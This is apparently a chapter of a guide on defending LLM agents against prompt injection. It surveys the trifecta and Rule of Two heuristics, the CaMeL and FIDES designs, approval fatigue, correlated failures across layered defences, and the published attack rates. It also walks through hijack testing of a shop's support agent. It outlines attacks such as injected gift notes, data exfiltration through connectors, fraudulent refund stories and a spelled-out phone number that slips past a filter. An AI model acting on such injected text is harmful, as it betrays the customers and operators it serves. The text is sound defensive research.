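Most teams won't draw up such a table for every agent, so security writers have proposed shorter rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text that makes it fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

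Willison lists 17 cases in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who assemble their own agents have no vendor to do this for them. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, provided all three parts of the trifecta by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish what it found in a proposed code change.

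The trifecta is a rule about stolen data. An agent that issues an unearned refund doesn't have to reveal anything, so a team that checked only for the trifecta could overlook the refund tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent have no more than two of these properties within one session:

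- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should at least have its actions checked through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant (A and B) searches the web and knows the user's details, but the user confirms every booking. A research assistant (A and C) browses freely in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent (B and C) changes a company's internal systems but reads only material from approved authors. An agent may also switch between pairs during a session, for instance by losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal data.

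As first built, the support agent had all three properties. The developers can't remove A, because the agent's job is to talk to strangers. They have narrowed B to the current customer's orders, and code now checks and caps the refunds under C. Whether these checks count as reliable validation depends on the code, and the rule doesn't include a test for deciding.

Developers can also assign the rule's letters too optimistically. The coding agent's inputs are trustworthy only while the accounts and computers of the people supplying them are secure, and the attackers in the Binance case controlled an employee's machine. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't deal with excessive privileges or false information in an agent's answer.

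### CaMeL

Under both rules, the agent's developers must give something up. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, instead tries to let an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose the agent's actions. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a customer asks the support agent to email them the delivery date of their latest parcel and a summary of its gift note. With CaMeL, this would happen:

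1. A planning model receives the customer's request and a description of the tools, but no orders or notes. It writes a short program that fetches the latest order, summarises the note, and sends the date and summary to the address on the account.
2. Ordinary code runs the program and stores each result in a variable. The planning model can refer to the variables but never sees what they contain.
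3. To summarise the note, the program calls a second model, which has no tools. An injection in the note may make this model write a false summary, but it can't add a step to the program.
4. The code labels every value with its origin and with the people who may read it. The summary inherits the note's labels.
5. Before each tool call, the code compares the labels with a policy. For an email, the address must come from a trusted source, and its owner must be allowed to read the contents. The address on the account passes. An address taken from the note would fail, and the code would block the email or ask a person.

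On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of user tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss can be larger in particular settings, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 30% for CaMeL and a similar design. Some of the loss is inherent, because the plan can't depend on anything the agent reads later. If a customer asks the agent to sort out whatever the note mentions, the planning model can't select the right tools in advance. Requests like this were also among the easiest for attackers to exploit in the adaptive tests by Ma and colleagues.

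The guarantee covers indirect injection. If the labels and policies are correct, text from an untrusted source can't change which tools the agent calls, and no tool call can send data to anyone the policy bars from reading it. The guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues make the same assumptions, so they exclude jailbreaks, direct injection and malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description.

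That is a large exclusion for the shop, because its users are customers and a customer may be the attacker. CaMeL would protect customers from malicious instructions in gift notes, but the planning model would still write a program for a customer who demanded a refund they weren't owed.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that attaches labels to data and updates them as the data moves through a system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues worked out detailed rules for applying it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), and built a planner, FIDES, based on those rules.

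A label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data, and a combination may go only to people who may read every part. If the buyer and the recipient may both read a gift note, but only the buyer may see the price, then for a message containing both

{buyer, recipient} ∩ {buyer} = {buyer}

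so the agent may send it to the buyer alone. An LLM mixes its inputs in ways that nobody can trace, so FIDES gives its output the combined label of everything it read.

The code then applies two policies. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to take it and the values it uses are trusted. It allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Developers can relax the first policy for particular values. For example, they can require an email's recipient to come from a trusted source but allow its text to draw on web search results.

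A simple agent with these rules soon becomes useless, because the first untrusted email it reads makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL's planner, FIDES can read a variable's contents when it needs to, but it can then no longer take consequential actions on its own.

FIDES can also have a model without tools answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text, without showing the planner the text itself. A one-bit answer leaves almost no room for injected instructions, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it. In the shop, the planner could learn whether a customer's email mentions a missing parcel without reading the email, although an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

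Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without the yes-or-no feature on AgentDojo. The table shows the number of successful injections and the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack. All the agents used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
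| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped the attacks, since FIDES without them still allowed 21 attacks. Averaged over the four environments, completion fell sharply, from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with policies. Better models reduce this loss. With the reasoning model o1, completion in the Travel environment rose from 41% to 68% because o1 made better use of the variables.

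Some tasks will fail with any model. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. In about 43% of the Banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of the Workspace tasks, the researchers classified the right action as depending on what the agent reads. A team considering such a design should sort a sample of its own users' requests the same way. The design would probably suit the shop, because customers usually state what they want.

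The zeros in the table mean that no injection broke the policies, though some may still have had an effect. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with policies, all in Slack. Costa and colleagues checked such cases by hand and discounted them, for example because the policy allowed the message or because the attack altered only text.

The labels also don't track everything an outsider can learn. FIDES blocks direct flows, in which private data ends up in a message or a tool call. But if an agent contacts a courier only about orders that contain medicine, the courier can infer what an order contains from the fact that the agent made contact. Preventing this too would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read something private.

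### Approvals and how people tire of them

When a policy check fails, the software can ask a person instead of blocking the action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this changes how testers should judge the drawbacks of these designs. Earlier comparisons gave the protected agent no person to ask, but let the undefended agent act freely, as though someone were watching every step. Many products already ask the user before each consequential action. The table compares agents under that practice, using o3-mini on AgentDojo, and shows the total number of approvals across all completed tasks.

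| Agent | Completed without any approval | Approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels, asks only if a policy check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES, gives its model the policies and labels so that the model can look for a plan that doesn't violate the policies. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user endorses an email without noticing an injection in it, every step that depends on that email loses its protection.

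Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark with simulated Reddit and GitLab sites. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading what other people wrote.

Limiting the number of approval requests matters because people stop reading them when there are too many, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. In their experiments, they assumed that a person would reject every malicious action and didn't measure how often real people do. An ordinary record of decisions won't show the problem either. If one in 500 refund requests in the shop's staff queue is fraudulent, someone who approves everything without looking is right 99.8% of the time.

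The shop can measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting fraudulent requests in the queue and counting how many they reject. If they reject six of 20, approval is a weak layer, and the shop should send fewer cases to the queue or give reviewers more time. After the theft, Binance similarly ran simulated phishing attacks on its employees. InternetUA reports that seven failed and that the company warned them they could lose their jobs if they failed again. Such threats may make people more careful but may also discourage them from reporting real mistakes.

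An attacker who has hijacked the agent can influence any explanation the agent writes for the reviewer. The shop's code should therefore fill in the approval screen from the order database and show where each value came from. A reviewer who sees "address taken from gift note" has a reason to check the address.

### Harm that permissions allow

A perfectly scoped agent can still give false answers. A gift note might cause it to tell the customer that the shop has a new helpline and give a fraudster's phone number. Scoping doesn't prevent this, because the agent makes no forbidden tool call and the customer is entitled to read the note. Such attacks seem to be easier. Those on the browser agents in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded more often when the attacker wanted only a changed answer than when the goal required an action. The shop can reduce this risk by displaying the note word for word under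 the sender's name, so that the customer doesn't mistake it for the shop's advice.

Permissions also can't block the misuse of an action they allow, so the false story about the broken lamp still works, and only the caps limit the loss.

Mistakes in the policies themselves may be the hardest to notice, because the software enforces a bad rule just as reliably. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' untrusted descriptions but showed the agent their dates and amounts, which were labelled as trusted. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, but in a real bank the sender chooses the amount, so an outsider could trigger the password change with a large enough transfer.

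The amounts counted as trusted because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That gives a clear baseline for an experiment, but it also means they based the labels on attacks they already knew. The shop's developers don't know which fields attackers will use, so they should treat every field as untrusted unless they can explain why no outsider can influence it. Customers choose their own names, for example, so a name can carry an injection as easily as a gift note can.

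Another shortcut is to relabel a document as trusted if an injection detector finds nothing in it. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that it can weaken the guarantee. The policy check would still be deterministic, but its result would depend on a detector that an adaptive attacker may be able to fool.

Testers can look for such mistakes by writing a unique phrase into every field that an outsider can reach, including names, addresses and file names, and checking that the phrase is still labelled untrusted wherever it appears. They can then call each tool with untrusted values and confirm that the code blocks whatever the policy forbids. Tools that the developers have classed as harmless need the closest look, because calls to them skip the policy checks.

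## Testing the layers together and stating the remaining risk

The support agent now has several layers of protection. A detector reads each chat and sends refund proposals from suspicious chats to staff. The model resists some manipulation by itself, code checks what it proposes, and permissions and caps limit what an attacker who hijacks the model can do. Security engineers call this defence in depth, which means arranging protection so that harm requires more than one layer to fail. The shop's testers have mostly measured each layer separately, which can't show how often the layers will fail together.

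### Why multiplying the pass rates misleads

Suppose three layers each let through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks are plausible, like a calm and detailed story about a broken lamp, and that each layer lets these through 90% of the time. Each layer still passes 10% of attacks overall, so it must pass the other 95% at some lower rate q:

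0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × q = 0.1, so q ≈ 5.8%

Even if the layers fail independently within each kind of attack, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ ≈ 3.7%

This is 37 times the first answer, even though testing each of the three layers separately would give the same results in both cases. An attacker who uses only plausible attacks succeeds 73% of the time (0.9³).

The rate goes up because each layer removes the easy attacks and leaves a harder mix for the next one. After the first layer, 45% of the surviving attacks are plausible. The second layer therefore passes 44% of what reaches it, and the third passes 84%. In general, if a(x) and b(x) are the probabilities that attack x gets past two layers, then

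average of a(x)b(x) = average of a(x) × average of b(x) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the same attacks tend to get past both layers. For the first two layers in the example, the formula gives 1% + 3.4% = 4.4%.

The shop's testers can measure this dependence by having every layer record its verdict without blocking anything. They then calculate what share of the attacks that got past the first layer also got past the second. If that share is much higher than the second layer's pass rate for all attacks, the two layers have a weakness in common.

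### Which layers fail together

The detector and the agent are both language models processing the same chat, so a story that works on one will often work on the other. A staff member who reads only that chat may believe it too. Using models from different companies probably helps somewhat, but CAISI's competition showed that some families of attack work across many models.

Giving the layers different information may help more. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests a classifier that sees the user's request and the model's response but never the untrusted text. If the user asked for a summary of a meeting and the model tries to rewrite the calendar entry, the classifier can flag the change without having read the injection. An attacker can't address this classifier directly, but can still choose an action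 that fits the request. The paper's classifiers were only moderately effective, even against attacks that hadn't adapted to them. This one also wouldn't help the shop against a lying customer, because then the request itself is the attack.

A deterministic check differs from all of these because wording doesn't affect it, so saying that it passes 10% of attacks makes little sense. The shop's code blocks every refund larger than what the customer paid, and it allows every £42.50 refund for a lamp that cost £42.50, whether or not the lamp is broken. Testers should therefore describe the check by the actions it allows and forbids, and use percentages only for the models.

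Deterministic layers can share weaknesses, though. A thief who steals a customer's password defeats both the login-bound order lookup and the check on who owns an order, because both rely on the login. The total refund cap still holds, since it doesn't depend on who is logged in.

### Published measurements of combined layers

Shi and colleagues measured two layers separately and then together. One was training against injections, which Google gave Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 2.0. The other was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told the model not to reveal private information. An automated attack called TAP tried to steal a passport number through a calendar tool:

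| System | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0, no defence | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained against injections | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 with the warning | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 with the warning | 6.2% |

Multiplying the two middle rates gives 10.2%, so the combination did somewhat better than expected if the two defences acted independently. Perhaps the trained model also follows the warning more reliably. But nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, which was written for exactly this kind of theft. Shi and colleagues think it probably overfits to their simple setting, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

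Anthropic's products use probes to inspect what tools return before the model acts on it, and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that these two layers fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other outgoing actions. That difference alone doesn't establish independence, because an injection plausible enough to pass the probes may well lead to an action plausible enough to pass the classifier.

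The table compares success rates per attempt with and without these layers. The coding results come from Gray Swan's stronger attacker in Anthropic's September tests, and the other two results are from July. The last column shows what share of the original success rate remained.

| Model and test | Layers added | Without | With | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, coding | Probes | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
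| Fable 5.1, coding | Probes | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Fable 5, coding | Probes | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | Probes | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | Probes | 7.14% | 5.11% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Probes and classifier | 31.5% | 0.08% | 0.3% |

With the probes, the success rate against Sonnet 5 fell to 15.76%, but it would have fallen to 3.9% if they had helped Sonnet 5 as much as they helped Opus 5. One explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resists the obvious attacks, so the attacks that still work on it are mostly ones the probes also miss. The published rates can't confirm this, because the probes may instead work less well with Sonnet 5. Either way, a buyer can't assume that a layer will help one model as much as it helps another.

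The browser result is far better. In September's version, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios with both the probes and the classifier on, though by the zero-success formula the true rate by scenario could still be 2.7%. Anthropic had developed those attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't tuned to the layers. It also gives no rates for either layer alone, so readers can't check whether the two failed independently. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes a targeted attack that succeeded 60–80% of the time in a small sample. An earlier commissioned test of the same layered product had found no successes in 72 scenarios run ten times each.

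Layers can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that check for misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and when the cyber classifier triggers, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Those requests accounted for every successful injection, with none among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The safeguard against misuse had apparently sent most requests to a model that was easier to hijack. However, the classifier didn't divide the requests at random, so Fable 5.1 might also have failed on some of those that went to Opus 4.8.

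A static test would have missed this. On Gray Swan's benchmark of existing attacks, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at nearly the same rate with the older model answering (0.06%) and without it (0.07%). Anthropic says it is working on these interaction effects.

Buyers can rarely make such comparisons for other companies' models. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests in four kinds of environment, OpenAI and Meta had each published them in one, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

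### Switching off one layer at a time

The shop's testers use a copy of the complete system, including its database, detector, refund code and staff queue, with invented customers and no real money. They first attack it with every layer on, then switch off one layer and attack again. Anthropic similarly tested its Claude for Chrome browser extension in three setups: the model alone, the model with its original safeguards and the model with improved ones.

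Each time testers remove a layer, the attacker has to search for new attacks, so that the test shows how much easier the attacker's job becomes without that layer. Replaying the old attacks would show only whether the layer had been stopping them.

For each configuration, an informed attacker posing as a customer pursues two goals, holding 60 conversations of up to 20 messages for each goal. The testers also run 200 honest requests.

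| Configuration | Unearned refund | Stranger's order details | Most paid in one conversation | Honest requests finished without staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All layers on | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 | £150 | 168 of 200 |
| Detector off | 19 of 60 | 0 of 60 | £150 | 177 of 200 |
| Output checks off | 33 of 60 | 0 of 60 | £150 | 170 of 200 |
| Login-bound lookups off | 14 of 60 | 22 of 60 | £150 | 169 of 200 |
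| Refund caps off | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 | £1,280 | 174 of 200 |

The caps lower the most paid in one conversation, but they show no benefit in the column for unearned refunds because they don't stop an attacker from getting one. Each layer therefore needs a measurement of the harm it is meant to reduce, because a single attack success rate would have hidden what two of these layers do.

The detector's value is unclear. The difference between 14 and 19 successes could easily be due to chance, and the testers would need about 450 conversations per configuration to detect a real difference of that size reliably. The detector also sends nine more out of 200 honest requests to staff. The shop might reasonably run the larger test before deciding whether to keep the detector.

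Switching off one layer at a time can also make two useful layers look unnecessary. The separate session and the customer's confirmation each stop a gift note from causing a refund, so the attack fails if only one is off but works if both are. Testing all 32 on-and-off combinations of five layers would take a lot of work, but there are only ten pairs, so the testers can try switching off each pair for the most serious goals.

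### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

The earlier tests all depend on the attacker's skill, but the last one doesn't because it assumes the attack has worked. It draws on the UK National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 guidance, in which David C writes that when an LLM can call tools, the impact of prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. Design should therefore focus more on deterministic safeguards that constrain the system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

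The testers replace the model with a program they control, which has the same tools, logins and session data, and then do the following:

1. List every way in which the model's output can affect anything, including tool calls, replies to customers and text that staff will read.
2. Send the most harmful value that each of these accepts, then repeat and combine them.
3. Run many sessions at once under different customers' logins, in case one malicious document has reached many chats.
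4. Record what got through, how long staff took to notice, and how long they took to shut the agent down.

The testers don't need to know any attack for this. Whatever text x an attacker sends, it can do harm through the agent only by way of the model's output f(x). If Y is the set of all outputs the surrounding software will accept, and h measures harm, then

h(f(x)) ≤ the maximum of h(y) over all y in Y

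for every x, including texts that nobody has thought of. The same holds for a sequence of outputs. Nobody can list all possible attack texts, but the shop's agent has only a few tools, each with a few fields, so its testers can examine the right-hand side fairly thoroughly.

The bound fails if the list of outputs leaves any out, such as automatically opened links like those in EchoLeak. Testers should therefore watch all network traffic during the test instead of relying on the list of tools. They should also assume the attacker knows everything in the system prompt, since a hijacked model can repeat it.

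| What the hijacked agent tries | Result | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unearned refunds | £1,000 in any 24 hours | The cap on all refunds |
| Reading other customers' orders | Nothing obtained | Lookups bound to the login |
| Sending data to an outside website | Nothing sent | Links restricted to named pages |
| Passing cases to staff | 3,000 in an hour | Nothing |
| Giving customers a fraudster's phone number | Every customer who is chatting | Nothing |

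Nobody had thought to make the last two into attack goals. The developers fix the first by allowing one open case per customer. The phone number is harder to fix. If the agent gave it to 400 customers in a day and 1% of them lost £500 each, customers would lose £2,000 in total, twice what the shop could lose in refunds. The developers add a rule that removes unknown phone numbers from replies, but the testers get around it by spelling out the digits. Code now displays the shop's real number permanently beside the chat, which helps customers who look at it but does not remove the risk.

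These results are upper limits, since a hijack of every chat at once is unlikely, but they still help with design. David C passes on a rule from a public discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The shop roughly follows this rule for gift notes. It breaks the rule for customers, because the model can still issue refunds after reading their messages, and customers have no right to issue their own. For them, the shop relies on the caps.

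The test also shows whether staff would notice an attack. David C recommends logging tool calls and responding to failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the testers' program makes 500 forbidden calls and no alert reaches staff, the shop is missing one of the few early signs of an attack.

### What the layers cost honest customers

Layers that share a weakness add less protection than their separate results suggest, but their false alarms can still add up. If three layers each wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they stop 5.9%. The shop should therefore measure false alarms, delay and completed tasks on the whole system, using the same configurations as in the attack tests.

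In Google's tests, Shi and colleagues used a filter for improbable text, set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The filter can catch strings of random tokens, but two of their three attack methods produce ordinary sentences. Their warning worked much better, but it may stop the agent from sharing private information with someone even when the user wants it to.

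Anthropic's Fable models provide an example of how developers can measure these drawbacks, although their safeguards are aimed at misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This isn't a false-positive rate, since some of those sessions were presumably harmful. The effect on completed work is easier to see in Fable 5.1, because Mythos 5.1 is the same model with fewer safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

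A developer may accept such drawbacks for a time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false positives. The shop can make the same kind of choice, provided it knows that its detector adds 0.8 seconds to each reply, or 16 seconds over a 20-reply chat, and creates extra cases for staff.

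### When to test again

NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks doesn't cover when an organisation should repeat a particular test, which depends on what has changed.

| Event | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New model version, or a change to the provider's safeguards | Adaptive and multi-turn attacks with a new search, then the tests with layers off |
| Reworded system prompt or new detector threshold | The catalogue, a short adaptive search and the honest requests |
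| New tool, data source or permission | The source-and-sink table and the assumed-hijack test |
| New refund cap or policy | Tests of the code and the assumed-hijack test |
| An incident, or a published attack on a similar agent | That attack, first as it stands and then adapted |
| Three months with none of these | Everything |

New models arrive often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after version 5.1. Replaying old attacks isn't enough to test a new model. When Shi and colleagues ran 1,799 prompts with attacks developed on Gemini 2.0 against Gemini 2.5, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New searches for attacks then reached rates as high as 94.6%, and they write that they would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the replay alone.

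Results from tests that assume the model has been hijacked remain valid when the model changes, because they don't depend on how it behaves. They become outdated when someone changes the tools or the code around the model. The provider's safeguards also need monitoring because, as Fable 5.1's rerouting shows, the model that answers may not be the one named in the contract.

### A statement of residual risk

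Residual risk is the harm that remains possible with every layer in place. David C says that the people who own the risk need to know that no product can remove it completely. The shop's testers write them this statement:

> This statement covers release 4.2 of the support agent, with the model version fixed on 2 November 2026 and no fallback model. Testers attacked the complete system from 16 to 27 November. One attacker was a customer chatting with the agent, with 20 messages per conversation, and the other was a stranger writing gift notes, with 50 attempts per request. Both knew the system prompt and all the defences, and could see the agent's tool calls. The customer obtained a refund outside the policy in 14 of 60 conversations (95% interval: 13% to 36%). The stranger caused no refund on any of eight requests, but got the agent to mislead the customer on five of them. Neither attacker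 obtained another customer's data. If an attacker controlled the agent completely, the shop could lose £1,000 in any 24 hours through automatic refunds, or £30,000 in 30 days if nobody responded. These figures exclude false claims that staff approve. The agent could also tell customers anything, and the testers can't put a limit on what customers might lose as a result. In a drill, staff withdrew the agent's refund rights 25 minutes after the first alert. With every layer on, the agent finished 168 of 200 honest requests without help from staff. The statement expires on 27 February 2027, or sooner if the shop changes the model, system prompt, detector, tools, permissions or caps, if the provider changes its safeguards, if an attack succeeds on the live system, or if somebody publishes a successful attack on a similar agent. The head of customer service has read this statement and accepts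 the risks.

Release 4.2 also passed all 600 catalogue cases, so the shop could truthfully have written "passed 600 injection tests", but that would have been little use to the head of customer service. The longer statement lets the shop compare £1,000 a day with what the agent saves in wages, and consider whether misleading customers is tolerable at all. If it isn't, the shop has to change the design, for instance by having the agent choose from prepared replies. David C adds that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

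A loss can also prove the statement wrong, unlike "passed 600 injection tests", which would still be true after any theft. If automatic refunds cost the shop £1,300 in one day, the code or the test has a fault, and somebody has to find it.
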